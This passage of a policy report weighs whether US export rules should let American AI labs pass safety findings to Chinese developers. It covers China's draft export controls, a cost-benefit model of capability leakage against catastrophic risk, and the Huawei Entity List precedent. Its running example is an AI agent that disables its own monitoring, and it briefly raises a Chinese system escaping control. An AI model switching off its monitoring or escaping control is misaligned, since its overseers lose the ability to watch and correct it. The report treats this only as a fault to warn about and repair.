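That explanation fits some kinds of safety work better than others. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that testing a model requires far less computing power than training one, which can take tens of thousands of chips. The account was defending Chinese policy, but the technical point is sound. Checking whether an agent disables its monitoring means running the agent, which its developer already does routinely.

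A finding can also save computing power. Suppose the American lab trained 30 versions of its agent, changing one reward at a time, before it found the cause of the fault. A developer that learned the cause from the lab might need only two training runs, one to correct its own agent and another to confirm the result. This makes the finding more valuable to a lab that is short of chips.

Broad safety training is harder to help with, because teaching a model to resist thousands of kinds of misuse takes repeated training and testing, and a memo replaces little of that. The shortage of chips for safety work is also partly a matter of priorities. A lab that spends its scarce chips on capability has chosen capability over safety, and more chips would not necessarily change that choice. American officials have another reason to be wary of the chip shortage as an explanation, because it is also an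 argument for relaxing chip controls.

Wang and colleagues found gaps in safety scores between developers, but these don't show whether Chinese developers would use the material, because a weak score could reflect a lack of knowledge, money or interest. For a newly discovered fault, though, the first obstacle is almost certainly lack of knowledge, because a developer can't fix a problem it hasn't heard of.

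### What Chinese experts want from an exchange

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views that Chinese specialists published around the May 2026 summit. These views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate in Beijing.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants any cooperation to be reciprocal, with both sides sharing red-teaming practice and methods for evaluating models and reporting safety incidents. But she writes that China would not accept being brought into risk assessments or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. She would also limit cooperation to high-risk subjects, including loss of control over autonomous systems, and does not want "AI security" used as a general excuse to restrict open models or scientific exchange.

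Her first principle suits an exchange between labs fairly well. Her objection to American frameworks causes more difficulty, because BIS would write the conditions of a US exception. A Chinese developer might welcome the monitoring test but refuse to let an American auditor see how it used the test.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security center at Tsinghua University, makes the broader case for cooperation in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). She argues that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse can spread harm across borders, and that a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning system for an attack. She favors expert talks on frontier risks, joint discussion of safety testing and better communication about major incidents. She thinks Washington has to stop seeing China only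 as a strategic rival, but she does not make cooperation conditional on relief from chip controls.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries treat each other as "co-risk bearers" and develop shared ways to classify and assess risks. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and published reports on AI terminology. That work could help with a common incident template. But all of these proposals concern discussion between experts, and none commits a company to handing over its test suite or training results.

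The evidence is mixed on whether Beijing would demand chips in return. Singer says the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024 wanted the United States to lift export controls. In July 2026, after US officials accused Moonshot AI of copying an Anthropic model, Bessent warned of possible sanctions. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that Chinese retaliation could end the AI dialogue and the leaders' September meeting. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its models.

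Yet the meeting took place, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the talks on alerts. Beijing may still raise chips whenever it sees an advantage, but its behavior in September suggests that it does not always insist on discussing them.

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部 2026). They took comments until November 15. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to CSET, exporters may not send prohibited technologies out of China under any circumstances. The restricted part of the catalog is much longer. Exporters need permission to send those technologies abroad, and other laws set out how officials review the exports.

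The ban would cover AI models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. The draft would restrict technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery rather than ban it, so a developer could export it with a license.

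For large models, 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine Southern Window, sets out three thresholds. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of them:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computational operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

BIS used the first figure in its 2025 rule on model weights. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would face restrictions regardless of its size.

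PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft names no models, but that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. 荣 adds Baidu's closed model, ERNIE 5.0, to that list. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has fewer parameters, at 1.6 trillion, but ranks in the top ten.

Separate thresholds apply to agents. One covers planning technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing the task and 90 percent success on the steps. Others cover coordination among at least 60 agents and reliable use of at least 200 outside tools. An agent that does long tasks for banks could plausibly cross the planning threshold, so a Chinese developer with the monitoring fault would have to consider whether explaining the fault would also reveal how its agent plans.

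The exemptions are generous. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licenses. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the state news agency's account of the ministry's explanation, reports that work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources would also qualify. The ministry says exporters in these cases could generally proceed as soon as they report the export.

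Access to a model over the internet is not a technology export under the draft. An American lab could therefore test a Chinese developer's hosted model without the developer needing a Chinese export license, even if the lab could not obtain the technology behind it. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department treated such access to Anthropic's models as an export.

The ministry's explanation mentions no relief for AI safety research or AI emergencies, although the detailed terms are in the draft's annex. The ministry does promise automatic licenses for restricted biomedical technology when an export is needed for a public-health emergency or humanitarian aid. Beijing could extend these licenses to AI incidents without creating a new kind of permission.

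Until the revised catalog takes effect, exporters must register before sending listed technology abroad. The duty applies when they transfer ownership, license foreign use or come under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases by notice, much as BIS can with an "is informed" letter. Exporters must name the recipient and describe the technology, its purpose and its expected price.

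Registration has not stopped every release. 玉渊谭天 reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it, published models and licensed foreign use within a week of the announcement. That is encouraging for open releases, which Beijing wants to support, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer could send a private memo to an American competitor.

Chinese policy could still tighten. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In those talks, according to RANE (2026), officials also considered making leaks of proprietary model technology an offense under the National Security Law. An engineer in Hangzhou who feared prosecution might listen to the American lab's warning and say nothing in return. Webster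 (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Xi called for both in his July speech on AI.

### What a Chinese developer could send back

The table shows how the draft would apply to a developer whose agent or model crosses one of the thresholds. The entries are interpretations, and the draft may change before it becomes final. China's laws on data and state secrets apply separately.

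| Material sent to an American lab | Would the draft restrict it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bare incident warning | Probably not | It reveals a fault, not the technology behind the agent |
| Alert with full logs | Possibly | Logs may show how an advanced agent plans or attacks |
| Test for the monitoring fault | Probably not | A simple test contains little of the agent's own technology |
| Cyber test suite | Probably, and the ban might cover parts of it | It may include methods for finding flaws or generating malicious code |
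| General alignment finding | Probably not | It describes a cause without the training details |
| Exact repair with reward settings | Probably | The settings may be part of the model's core technology |
| Published paper or released code | No | It is already public |

For restricted items, the developer might qualify for an automatic license by making the exchange part of a joint research project. It would have to show that a few calls and a memo count as joint research. Publishing the material would also avoid the restrictions, if it were safe to publish.

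American rules depend mainly on who receives the material, while the Chinese draft depends mainly on what the technology is. So an American lab can probably send DeepSeek its exact repair today without a license, but DeepSeek might need a Chinese license to send back its own. An exchange with Zhipu would be harder, because the American lab needs a license to start it and Zhipu might need one to reply.

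### Should reciprocity be a condition?

There is a reasonable case for requiring Chinese developers to share findings in return. Americans would learn about failures in Chinese models that US models may also have, and a developer that sent back useful findings would show that it took safety seriously. Cai's principle suggests that Chinese experts would not find the requirement offensive. A promise of future access might also persuade Beijing to ease its own controls.

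But a condition is useful only if the United States would be better off withholding the material when China refuses. Suppose a warning is worth 10 points to the United States because it makes widely used agents safer, loses 2 points through capability leakage, and might bring a reply worth 3. If BIS allows the warning unconditionally and the chance of a reply is 20 percent, the expected gain is 8.6 points. If BIS allows it only in return for a reply, the gain is 11 points when the developer agrees and zero when it doesn't. The condition raises the expected gain only if more than 78 percent of developers would agree.

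The balance can be different for an exact repair. If sending one brings the United States 4 points of benefit and 5 points of harm, sending it for nothing is a net loss of 1 point. A guaranteed reply worth 3 points would turn that into a net gain of 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how reciprocity can justify sending material that the United States would otherwise have good reason to keep.

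Incident alerts and general findings should therefore be shared in the hope of a reply in kind, but not on condition of one. A developer may be unable to reciprocate because its own government hasn't issued a license, and a warning about a fault that threatens bank customers shouldn't wait for that license. A strict exchange rule also wouldn't guarantee useful replies, since a reluctant developer could comply by sending trivial findings.

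BIS could reasonably ask for something in return for test suites and exact repairs, though it need not be an equivalent secret. The recipient could report whether its agent had the fault, whether the repair worked and whether it had applied the repair to models in use. Such a report would probably contain no technology that the Chinese draft restricts, and the American lab would learn whether its material had been used.

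## Does the reduction in catastrophic risk outweigh the leakage?

On the illustrative numbers below, sending one well-chosen safety finding to China removes about three times as much catastrophic risk as it adds. This reverses if more than about one release in 15 gives away something far more valuable than intended, or if a month of America's lead matters more than three times as much as assumed. Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which of them the result depends on most.

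### A simple model

Suppose the American lab sends one unpublished finding to China. A catastrophe here means an event within the next ten years that kills at least a million people or does comparable damage. The two sides of the comparison are:

Benefit = (chance of catastrophe) × (chance of adoption) × (fraction removed) × (chance of not learning in time)

Cost = (months given away) × (added risk per month) × (chance of not having it anyway)

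| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Probability that a Chinese system causes a catastrophe through the failure that the finding addresses | 1% |
| Chance of adoption | Probability that the recipient acts on the finding | 0.3 |
| Fraction removed | Share of that risk that disappears if it does | 0.1 |
| Chance of not learning in time | Probability that the recipient would otherwise have missed the finding until too late | 0.5 |
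| Months given away | How much sooner Chinese developers reach a given level of capability because of the release | 0.1 (three days) |
| Added risk per month | Rise in the chance of a catastrophe, from any cause, for each month of American lead lost | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance of not having it anyway | Probability that the commercially useful part would not have reached China by another route | 0.5 |

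The benefit of sharing is 1% × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.015 percentage points. The harm from leakage is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.005 points. The benefit therefore outweighs the harm, and would do so as long as the release gave away less than 0.3 months, or about nine days.

A 1 percent chance of catastrophe is high for a single fault. That estimate might be reasonable for a fault that many powerful agents share, but for agents that only process bank payments, even 0.1 percent could be too high. At 0.1 percent, the benefit falls to 0.0015 points, which is less than the harm from leakage. In that case, the lab could still send a warning without details, which reveals almost nothing, but it should not share the reward settings.

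The other inputs also vary with the material. A developer is more likely to adopt a repair that makes its product more reliable, and the fraction of risk removed could even be negative if the repair leads an army to deploy an AI agent. The model also leaves out ordinary accidents, anything the Chinese developer sends in return, and weapons knowledge, which can do harm without making any AI system more capable.

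### The effect of mistakes

Some releases will contain more than the lab intended. An engineer sharing a safety finding might attach a file that also explains a new training method, which would save the recipient three months of work.

If this happens in one release out of 50, the average release gives away about 0.16 months and the average harm rises to 0.008 points, which is still less than the benefit. If it happens in one out of ten, the averages are 0.39 months and almost 0.020 points, and the harm exceeds the benefit. The one bad release then accounts for over three-quarters of what the ten give away, so preventing large mistakes matters more than reducing routine leakage.

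Three months is a pessimistic estimate for most mistakes, though labs sometimes have secrets worth that much. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several competitors produced their own within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team needed about seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, from limited public information. A full explanation could have shortened either effort considerably. But a recipient that understood a new method immediately would still have to train a model with it, while the American labs kept advancing.

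Most misplaced files would reveal much less. If the typical mistake gave away one month of lead, the benefits of sharing would outweigh the leakage unless more than one release in five was a mistake.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The share of the American lead over China that a release would use up depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. On that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony given to a congressional commission in April 2026, similarly put them about half a year behind.

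The gap between American and Chinese models appeared to shrink in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot says the model is comparable to the best American ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire, who advocates tighter controls, says it is probably China's most capable model.

The most detailed estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). Using early results and Epoch's method, the analyst calculated that Kimi K3 matched models American labs had released 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The same comparison on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. More than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese labs do well.

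Those figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. The gap is longer if measured by how long China needs to match the best American model. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after Anthropic released it to selected users in April 2026.

The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. A Chinese model can therefore be nearly as useful as its American rivals for everyday tasks but far behind them in an ability that matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

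Sources also disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7 percent, down from at least 17.5 points in May 2023 (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). CAISI found that the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that chip controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

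Five months is a reasonable middle estimate of the lead in general ability after Kimi K3, though it could easily be wrong by several months. A release that gave away 0.1 months would use up 2 percent of that lead, and a mistake that gave away three months would use up 60 percent. According to scaling01, the length of programming tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, 0.1 months of progress makes the tasks less than 2 percent longer, and three months makes them almost 70 percent longer.

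### What already reaches Chinese developers

Releasing safety information does less harm if China would have obtained the useful part anyway, and a lot of useful information already gets out. Competitors study each frontier model, work out the main advances and reproduce them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time models with published weights take to catch up has halved with each generation.

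Chinese developers also copy American models' outputs. In distillation, a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. The technique is standard, but Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic say Chinese firms have used it in breach of the companies' terms of service.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that a US government advisory accuses six Chinese companies of drawing on models from four American labs since late 2024. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) lists Zhipu among the accused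 developers. Zhipu may therefore already be training on American models' answers, even though the lab probably can't send it a safety memo without a license.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. Epoch AI thinks it might let a lab reach similar results with several times less computing power, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold shortage. The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that American outputs give a model a good start in reasoning but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

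CNAS, another Washington think tank, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that measuring the benefit of the copied data directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without it, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Because capable companies keep investing in the practice, CNAS infers that it is worthwhile. Their investment is reasonable evidence that the practice helps, but it doesn't show how many months it saves.

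American companies also sell training data to Chinese labs. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that policymakers have ignored this trade while focusing on chips, and that existing law could stop it. Lohn adds that China recruits or coerces researchers abroad and that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. Some knowledge also flows from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

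These routes carry capability much better than safety findings. A developer can use millions of Claude's answers to train another model to write code, but won't learn from them why an agent switches off its monitoring. A developer that trains on an agent's work might copy the fault along with the skill. So the chance that a developer would otherwise lack the capability information may be lower than 0.5, even if the chance that it would otherwise lack the safety warning is not. If the chance for capability information were 0.25, the lab could give away up to 0.6 months before the harm exceeded the benefit.

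How much a leak would help Chinese developers depends on whether they could get the material another way. The realistic office tasks in the lab's test suite resemble training data that these developers can already buy, so sending them the tasks would add little to what they have. The developers are much less likely to obtain the exact reward settings behind an unpublished repair. If they had no other way to get those settings, the break-even point would fall to 0.15 months.

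The existing routes may also narrow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026). A House committee has unanimously approved a bill against distillation. If these efforts succeed, each safety release will give away more than it does now.

### Does a longer lead make a catastrophe less likely?

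The added risk per month is the most contested number in the model. People who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions because they estimate it differently.

| View of the American lead | Added risk per month lost (points) | Cost of giving away 0.1 months (points) | Net effect of sharing | Sharing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 0 | 0 | Risk falls by 0.015 points | Never |
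| It helps somewhat | 0.1 | 0.005 | Risk falls by 0.010 points | 0.3 months |
| It is decisive | 1 | 0.05 | Risk rises by 0.035 points | 0.03 months (under a day) |

Anyone who thinks that losing a month of lead would raise the chance of a catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points should oppose this release. With a five-month lead, that threshold equals an increase of 1.5 percentage points from losing the whole lead.

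The lead is valuable partly because American labs could use it to work on safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to slow down together even without a deal with China. That is easier if no Chinese developer is about to overtake them. There is some evidence that labs already use their lead this way. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing may delay American releases by about a month compared with Chinese ones.

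This argument depends on what the labs do. If they use every month of their lead to build stronger models as fast as they can, the lead does not make them more cautious. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, what matters is how large the gap would be if American labs did slow down. Distillation is a particular worry because it can pass on gains from each new American model, while a safety memo helps its recipient once.

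The security argument doesn't depend on anyone slowing down. CNAS reports that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and expects stronger models to make attacks on American infrastructure faster and harder to detect. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications and found several military-linked institutions collecting American models' outputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Help given to a commercial developer could therefore end up in military systems.

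The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* takes the opposite view, arguing that a lead of a few months has almost no military value because armed forces need years to turn new AI into a battlefield advantage. This argument is convincing for weapons that armies have to buy, test and train soldiers to use, but weaker for cyberattacks, because hackers can use a better model almost as soon as they get it.

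Another reason for doubt is that, according to Lohn's testimony, American companies are trying to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while Chinese companies mainly want cheap models that many people will use. If so, a few extra days of progress might win a Chinese developer some customers without bringing it closer to a decisive breakthrough. Some people might even argue that the American lead increases risk, for example by pushing Chinese developers to skip tests to catch up. On that view, the added risk per month is negative, and leakage is a second benefit.

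A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader could then pull further ahead each month. CNAS thinks AI is approaching that point. But in September 2026, JS Denain of Epoch AI said in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026) that what the labs had published was not strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, though he thought the possibility important enough to track. By December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing newer evidence that powerful AI might arrive sooner than expected.

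But someone who expects very powerful systems soon has reason both to value each month of lead more and to worry more that a Chinese system will escape control. If a month is worth 1 point and the chance of a catastrophe through the fault is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the benefit of sharing is 0.075 points and the harm is 0.05, so sharing again does more good than harm. Opponents who assign a higher value to the lead but not a higher chance of catastrophe need to explain why Chinese systems would become so important without becoming more dangerous.

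Even people who think the lead is decisive should usually accept a bare warning about a serious fault. If the warning shortens the lead by 0.01 months, or about seven hours, then on their view it does 0.005 points of harm, a third of the benefit in the original example. Their objection to sharing test suites and exact repairs is much stronger.

### What the exception itself would add

An export exception should get credit only for material that labs would not have shared without it. Suppose American labs have 20 findings that would reduce risk if Chinese developers had them. They publish ten, privately send five to unlisted companies such as DeepSeek, and keep three secret for commercial reasons. If the exception, combined with relief for listed companies, led labs to share the last two, it would account for a tenth of the findings.

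The exception's benefit could be even smaller, because it would mainly help developers on the Entity List. If those companies build a quarter of the Chinese systems at risk, the 1 percent chance of catastrophe falls to 0.25 percent and the benefit to about 0.004 points. The harm from leakage might not fall as much, because other Chinese developers can learn from whichever company receives the material. But if DeepSeek already has the same memo, sending it to Zhipu reveals little more.

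The extra releases that the exception brings about might also be riskier than the rest. Labs tend to publish what they consider harmless, while lawyers hesitate over files that contain training details. Suppose labs make 100 releases, and two are mistakes that give away three months each. On average, sharing still reduces risk. But if 90 of the releases would have happened without the exception and both mistakes are among the other ten, those ten give away an average of 0.68 months each. This adds an average of 0.034 points of risk per release, more than twice what each release removes. The exception would then increase risk even though safety sharing as a whole reduced it.

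Labs also hold back some harmless information, though. A lawyer may block a warning just because the recipient is Zhipu and the rules are unclear. An exception that released only such harmless messages would gain nearly all of their benefit with very little leakage.

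## What happened when the rules were opened for contact with Huawei?

BIS has already allowed contact with a listed Chinese company for particular purposes. After it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, it still let Americans tell the company about security flaws and, with interruptions, work with it on technical standards. The permission for security flaws remains in force, but only for Huawei and its affiliates. BIS needed three rules over five years to bring the permission for standards work to its present form.

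### The listing and its side effects

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on May 16, 2019, citing an indictment that accused the company of violating US sanctions on Iran. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a license to send them anything subject to the EAR, set a presumption of denial and ruled out license exceptions.

The listing also affected people who had nothing to do with Iran. A trade association later told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural American phone carriers used Huawei equipment, which needed security patches. Engineers from Huawei and American companies also sat on the same committees, writing the technical standards that let phones and networks from different makers work together. After the listing, an American who explained an unpublished design to one of these committees might be making an illegal export.

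Huawei could stay on those committees because the EAR restrict what Americans release, not which meetings a Chinese company attends. The Americans were therefore under pressure to say less or stay away. A year after the listing, BIS noted that Huawei was still active in many important standards bodies and that organizations had been asking what American companies could do there.

### A 90-day license that lasted 15 months

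Four days after the listing, BIS partly reversed it with a temporary general license. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the license would give phone operators time to make other arrangements, according to the Department of Commerce (2019). BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed four activities for 90 days:

- maintaining existing networks under contracts signed by May 16
- supporting Huawei phones that were already on sale
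- telling Huawei about security vulnerabilities in items it owned, possessed or controlled
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognized international bodies

The license lifted only the requirement that came from the Entity List. American companies still needed a license to send Huawei anything that had required one before the listing. For these four purposes, BIS went back to treating Huawei much like an unlisted Chinese company. A similar license for AI safety would put Zhipu in the same position as DeepSeek, which isn't listed.

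Companies had trouble telling what the license covered. BIS received many questions about the network, phone and standards permissions. BIS said in its explanation that the vulnerability permission extended to handsets, but didn't mention them in the binding text.

BIS extended the license in August 2019 and tightened it in a rule published in the Federal Register (2019). Companies could still fix bugs in Huawei's software, but their updates could not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original. That limit is workable for a phone network, where an engineer can usually tell a patch from a new feature. It would be harder to apply to the lab's repair for the monitoring fault, which both corrects a defect and makes the agent more useful to a bank.

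Before the August rule, an American company wrote its own statement of why an export qualified and kept it on file. The rule required the company to get a signed statement from Huawei before exporting, in which Huawei listed the items with their export classifications and promised to show records to US officials on request. BIS estimated that the change would add 787 hours of paperwork a year across all users, less than half of one employee's working year.

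The rule was awkward for security warnings because a researcher who had found a flaw in a Huawei router couldn't describe it to Huawei until Huawei had certified what it was about to receive. An email was enough for the certification, so a cooperative recipient might have signed within hours. But if the same rule applied to AI incidents, an American lab would have to ask Zhipu's lawyers to classify a warning they hadn't seen.

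### The permission that survived

BIS first issued the license for 90 days, then kept extending it for short periods. Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Renews Temporary General License for Huawei* (2020) lists the renewal to April 1, 2020 as the third. BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020) moved the end date to August 13, almost 15 months after the license began.

In March 2020 BIS asked the public whether to continue the license. It received 25 comments, which it summarized when it ended the license. All 13 companies and trade associations that commented wanted to keep it, and many asked BIS to make it permanent or at least extend it for longer at a time. The other 12 comments came from individuals or anonymous writers, who sharply criticized Huawei, the license or both, and urged BIS to end the license immediately.

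BIS let most of the license expire but kept the vulnerability permission because it found the comments on cybersecurity "particularly persuasive". Commenters had argued that a network is only as secure as its weakest link, that finding a flaw and writing and testing a patch takes cooperation among everyone involved, including Huawei, and that unpatched Huawei devices put American users at risk. BIS could accept these arguments for protecting Huawei's customers without changing its view of Huawei.

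The permission that remains is a footnote to the Huawei entries, with almost the same criteria as the temporary license. The research must protect networks that belong to a third party, such as a phone company serving its own customers. The footnote has no end date. It also doesn't require a signed statement from Huawei, so a researcher can use it faster than the temporary license it replaced.

The temporary license ran through Thursday, August 13, 2020, and the footnote that replaced it took effect on Monday, August 17. On paper, nobody had special permission to warn Huawei about a vulnerability during the three days between. That gap probably did little harm, but three days could matter a great deal for an AI incident alert.

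### Five years of rules on standards

BIS dropped the permission for 5G standards in August 2019, after only three months, explaining that existing rules were sufficient. ANSI, which coordinates American standards work, held broadly the same view. Its *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019) quotes a June letter to BIS in which ANSI relied on the EAR's provisions for published information.

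BIS also posted an advisory opinion confirming that the exclusion for published information applied to standards work. But a company still needed a license to give Huawei technology that was subject to the EAR, even in a standards meeting. The exclusion was little help to an engineer whose colleagues asked why a proposal worked, since the answer might not be in any public document.

After ten months, BIS replaced the opinion with a new permission. BIS's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) amended the 93 entries that covered Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. Americans could release technology to them without a license if the purpose was to help develop or revise a standard in a "standards organization". The technology had to be EAR99 or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is one of the lightest levels of control. Companies still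 had to follow the EAR's record-keeping rules.

The Commerce Department did not want Huawei's listing to keep American companies out of important standards work, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies to Huawei* (2020). Technology and telecom companies had asked for the change, according to *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Technology to Huawei* (2020).

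The 2020 rule still left companies unsure, and its text suggests several reasons. BIS explained that Americans could release the technology to "members of a standards organization", including Huawei, but it amended only Huawei's entries. The license requirements for other listed companies still applied when their engineers were in the room. The rule covered technology but not software, so it didn't cover code included in a proposal. Companies also had to work out whether each group they belonged to met the rule's definition of a standards organization, which BIS had taken from a White House budget office circular on voluntary consensus bodies.

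In September 2022, BIS said it was responding to concerns about whether companies needed licenses to release "low-level technology" to listed parties for legitimate standards work, according to WorldECR's *BIS interim final rule will help US companies meet standards* (2022). The new rule applied to everyone on the Entity List, provided the participants intended to publish the standard, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Further Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities* explains. It also added software at the same low levels of control. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Amends Licensing Requirements with Respect to Standards-Related Activities*, the rule also added some encryption technology and software, which companies could release to help make 5G networks secure but not to develop 5G products.

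BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) moved the permission from the section on listed entities to the part of the EAR that defines the regulations' scope, turning it into an exclusion. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* describes this change. Hogan Lovells' *BIS Amends EAR to Expand Standards-Related Activity Exemptions* (2024) notes that BIS also broadened its definition of standards work.

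| Date | Legal form | What Americans could release for standards work | Listed recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2019 | Clause in the temporary license | What 5G standards required, if it had needed no license before the listing | Huawei and 68 affiliates |
| August 19, 2019 | Advisory opinion | Published information | Any |
| June 18, 2020 | Exception in the Huawei entries | Low-level technology | Huawei and 114 affiliates |
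| September 9, 2022 | General authorization | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption for 5G security | Any |
| July 18, 2024 | Exclusion from the EAR | Certain technology and software, if the standard is public or meant to be | Any |

### Did Americans return, and did anything leak?

BIS's explanations suggest that the 2020 rule did not fully solve the problem. More than two years later, BIS was still answering questions about whether companies needed licenses. In 2024 it was still responding to concerns that export rules were reducing American involvement in legitimate standards work, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. These statements are good evidence that the uncertainty lasted, but much weaker evidence about attendance, because they include no count of the engineers who stayed away or came back. BIS also had reason to stress the problem when justifying a new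 rule.

The clearest official statement on leakage is from August 2020, when BIS rejected the claim that the temporary license had undermined national security. BIS had some basis for this view, since it could request companies' certifications and logs, and it referred to its knowledge of how they had used the license. But it defended the license by pointing to its limited scope, and did not describe any inspection of what companies had sent.

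BIS then widened the standards permission twice, which it probably would not have done if it had seen serious harm. This is only weak evidence that little leaked, because an engineer can say too much in a meeting without leaving a record. The 2024 change probably makes such mistakes harder to find, because companies had to keep EAR records of what they released under the 2020 rule but generally do not have to keep them for information outside the EAR.

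Even clear proof that standards work leaked nothing important would not settle whether AI safety information can be shared safely. BIS had limited the permission to low-level technology, and most of what participants said was meant to contribute to a public document. A Chinese competitor that learned it early gained little more than some time, whereas unpublished reward settings from AI training could be worth considerably more.

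### How much of this applies to AI safety?

An AI lab faces much the same legal problem as the standards engineers did. Most alignment findings and test suites are probably EAR99, so their classification alone would not have excluded them even from the 2020 standards rule. The main obstacle is that the recipient is on the Entity List. As on the standards committees, the listing also affects the two sides unequally, since Zhipu can keep building agents whether or not an American lab is allowed to tell it about the monitoring fault.

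The biggest difference is that participants in a standards meeting can share unpublished technology because they intend to publish the result, while the lab may want to keep its test suite and the instructions that trigger the fault confidential. Standards also take time to negotiate, and an incident alert has to go out sooner.

Vulnerability disclosure is a closer match for an AI safety alert, because the sender can keep the flaw private while the recipient repairs it. By permitting it, BIS has accepted that Americans may sometimes need to give a listed Chinese company confidential technical information to protect other people. But the Huawei footnote covers flaws in things that Huawei owns, possesses or controls, whereas an American lab usually finds a fault in its own model and suspects that a Chinese model has it too. A permission worded like the footnote would fit a warning that Zhipu's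 agent had disabled its monitoring, but it would fit less well if the lab had seen only its own agent do so.

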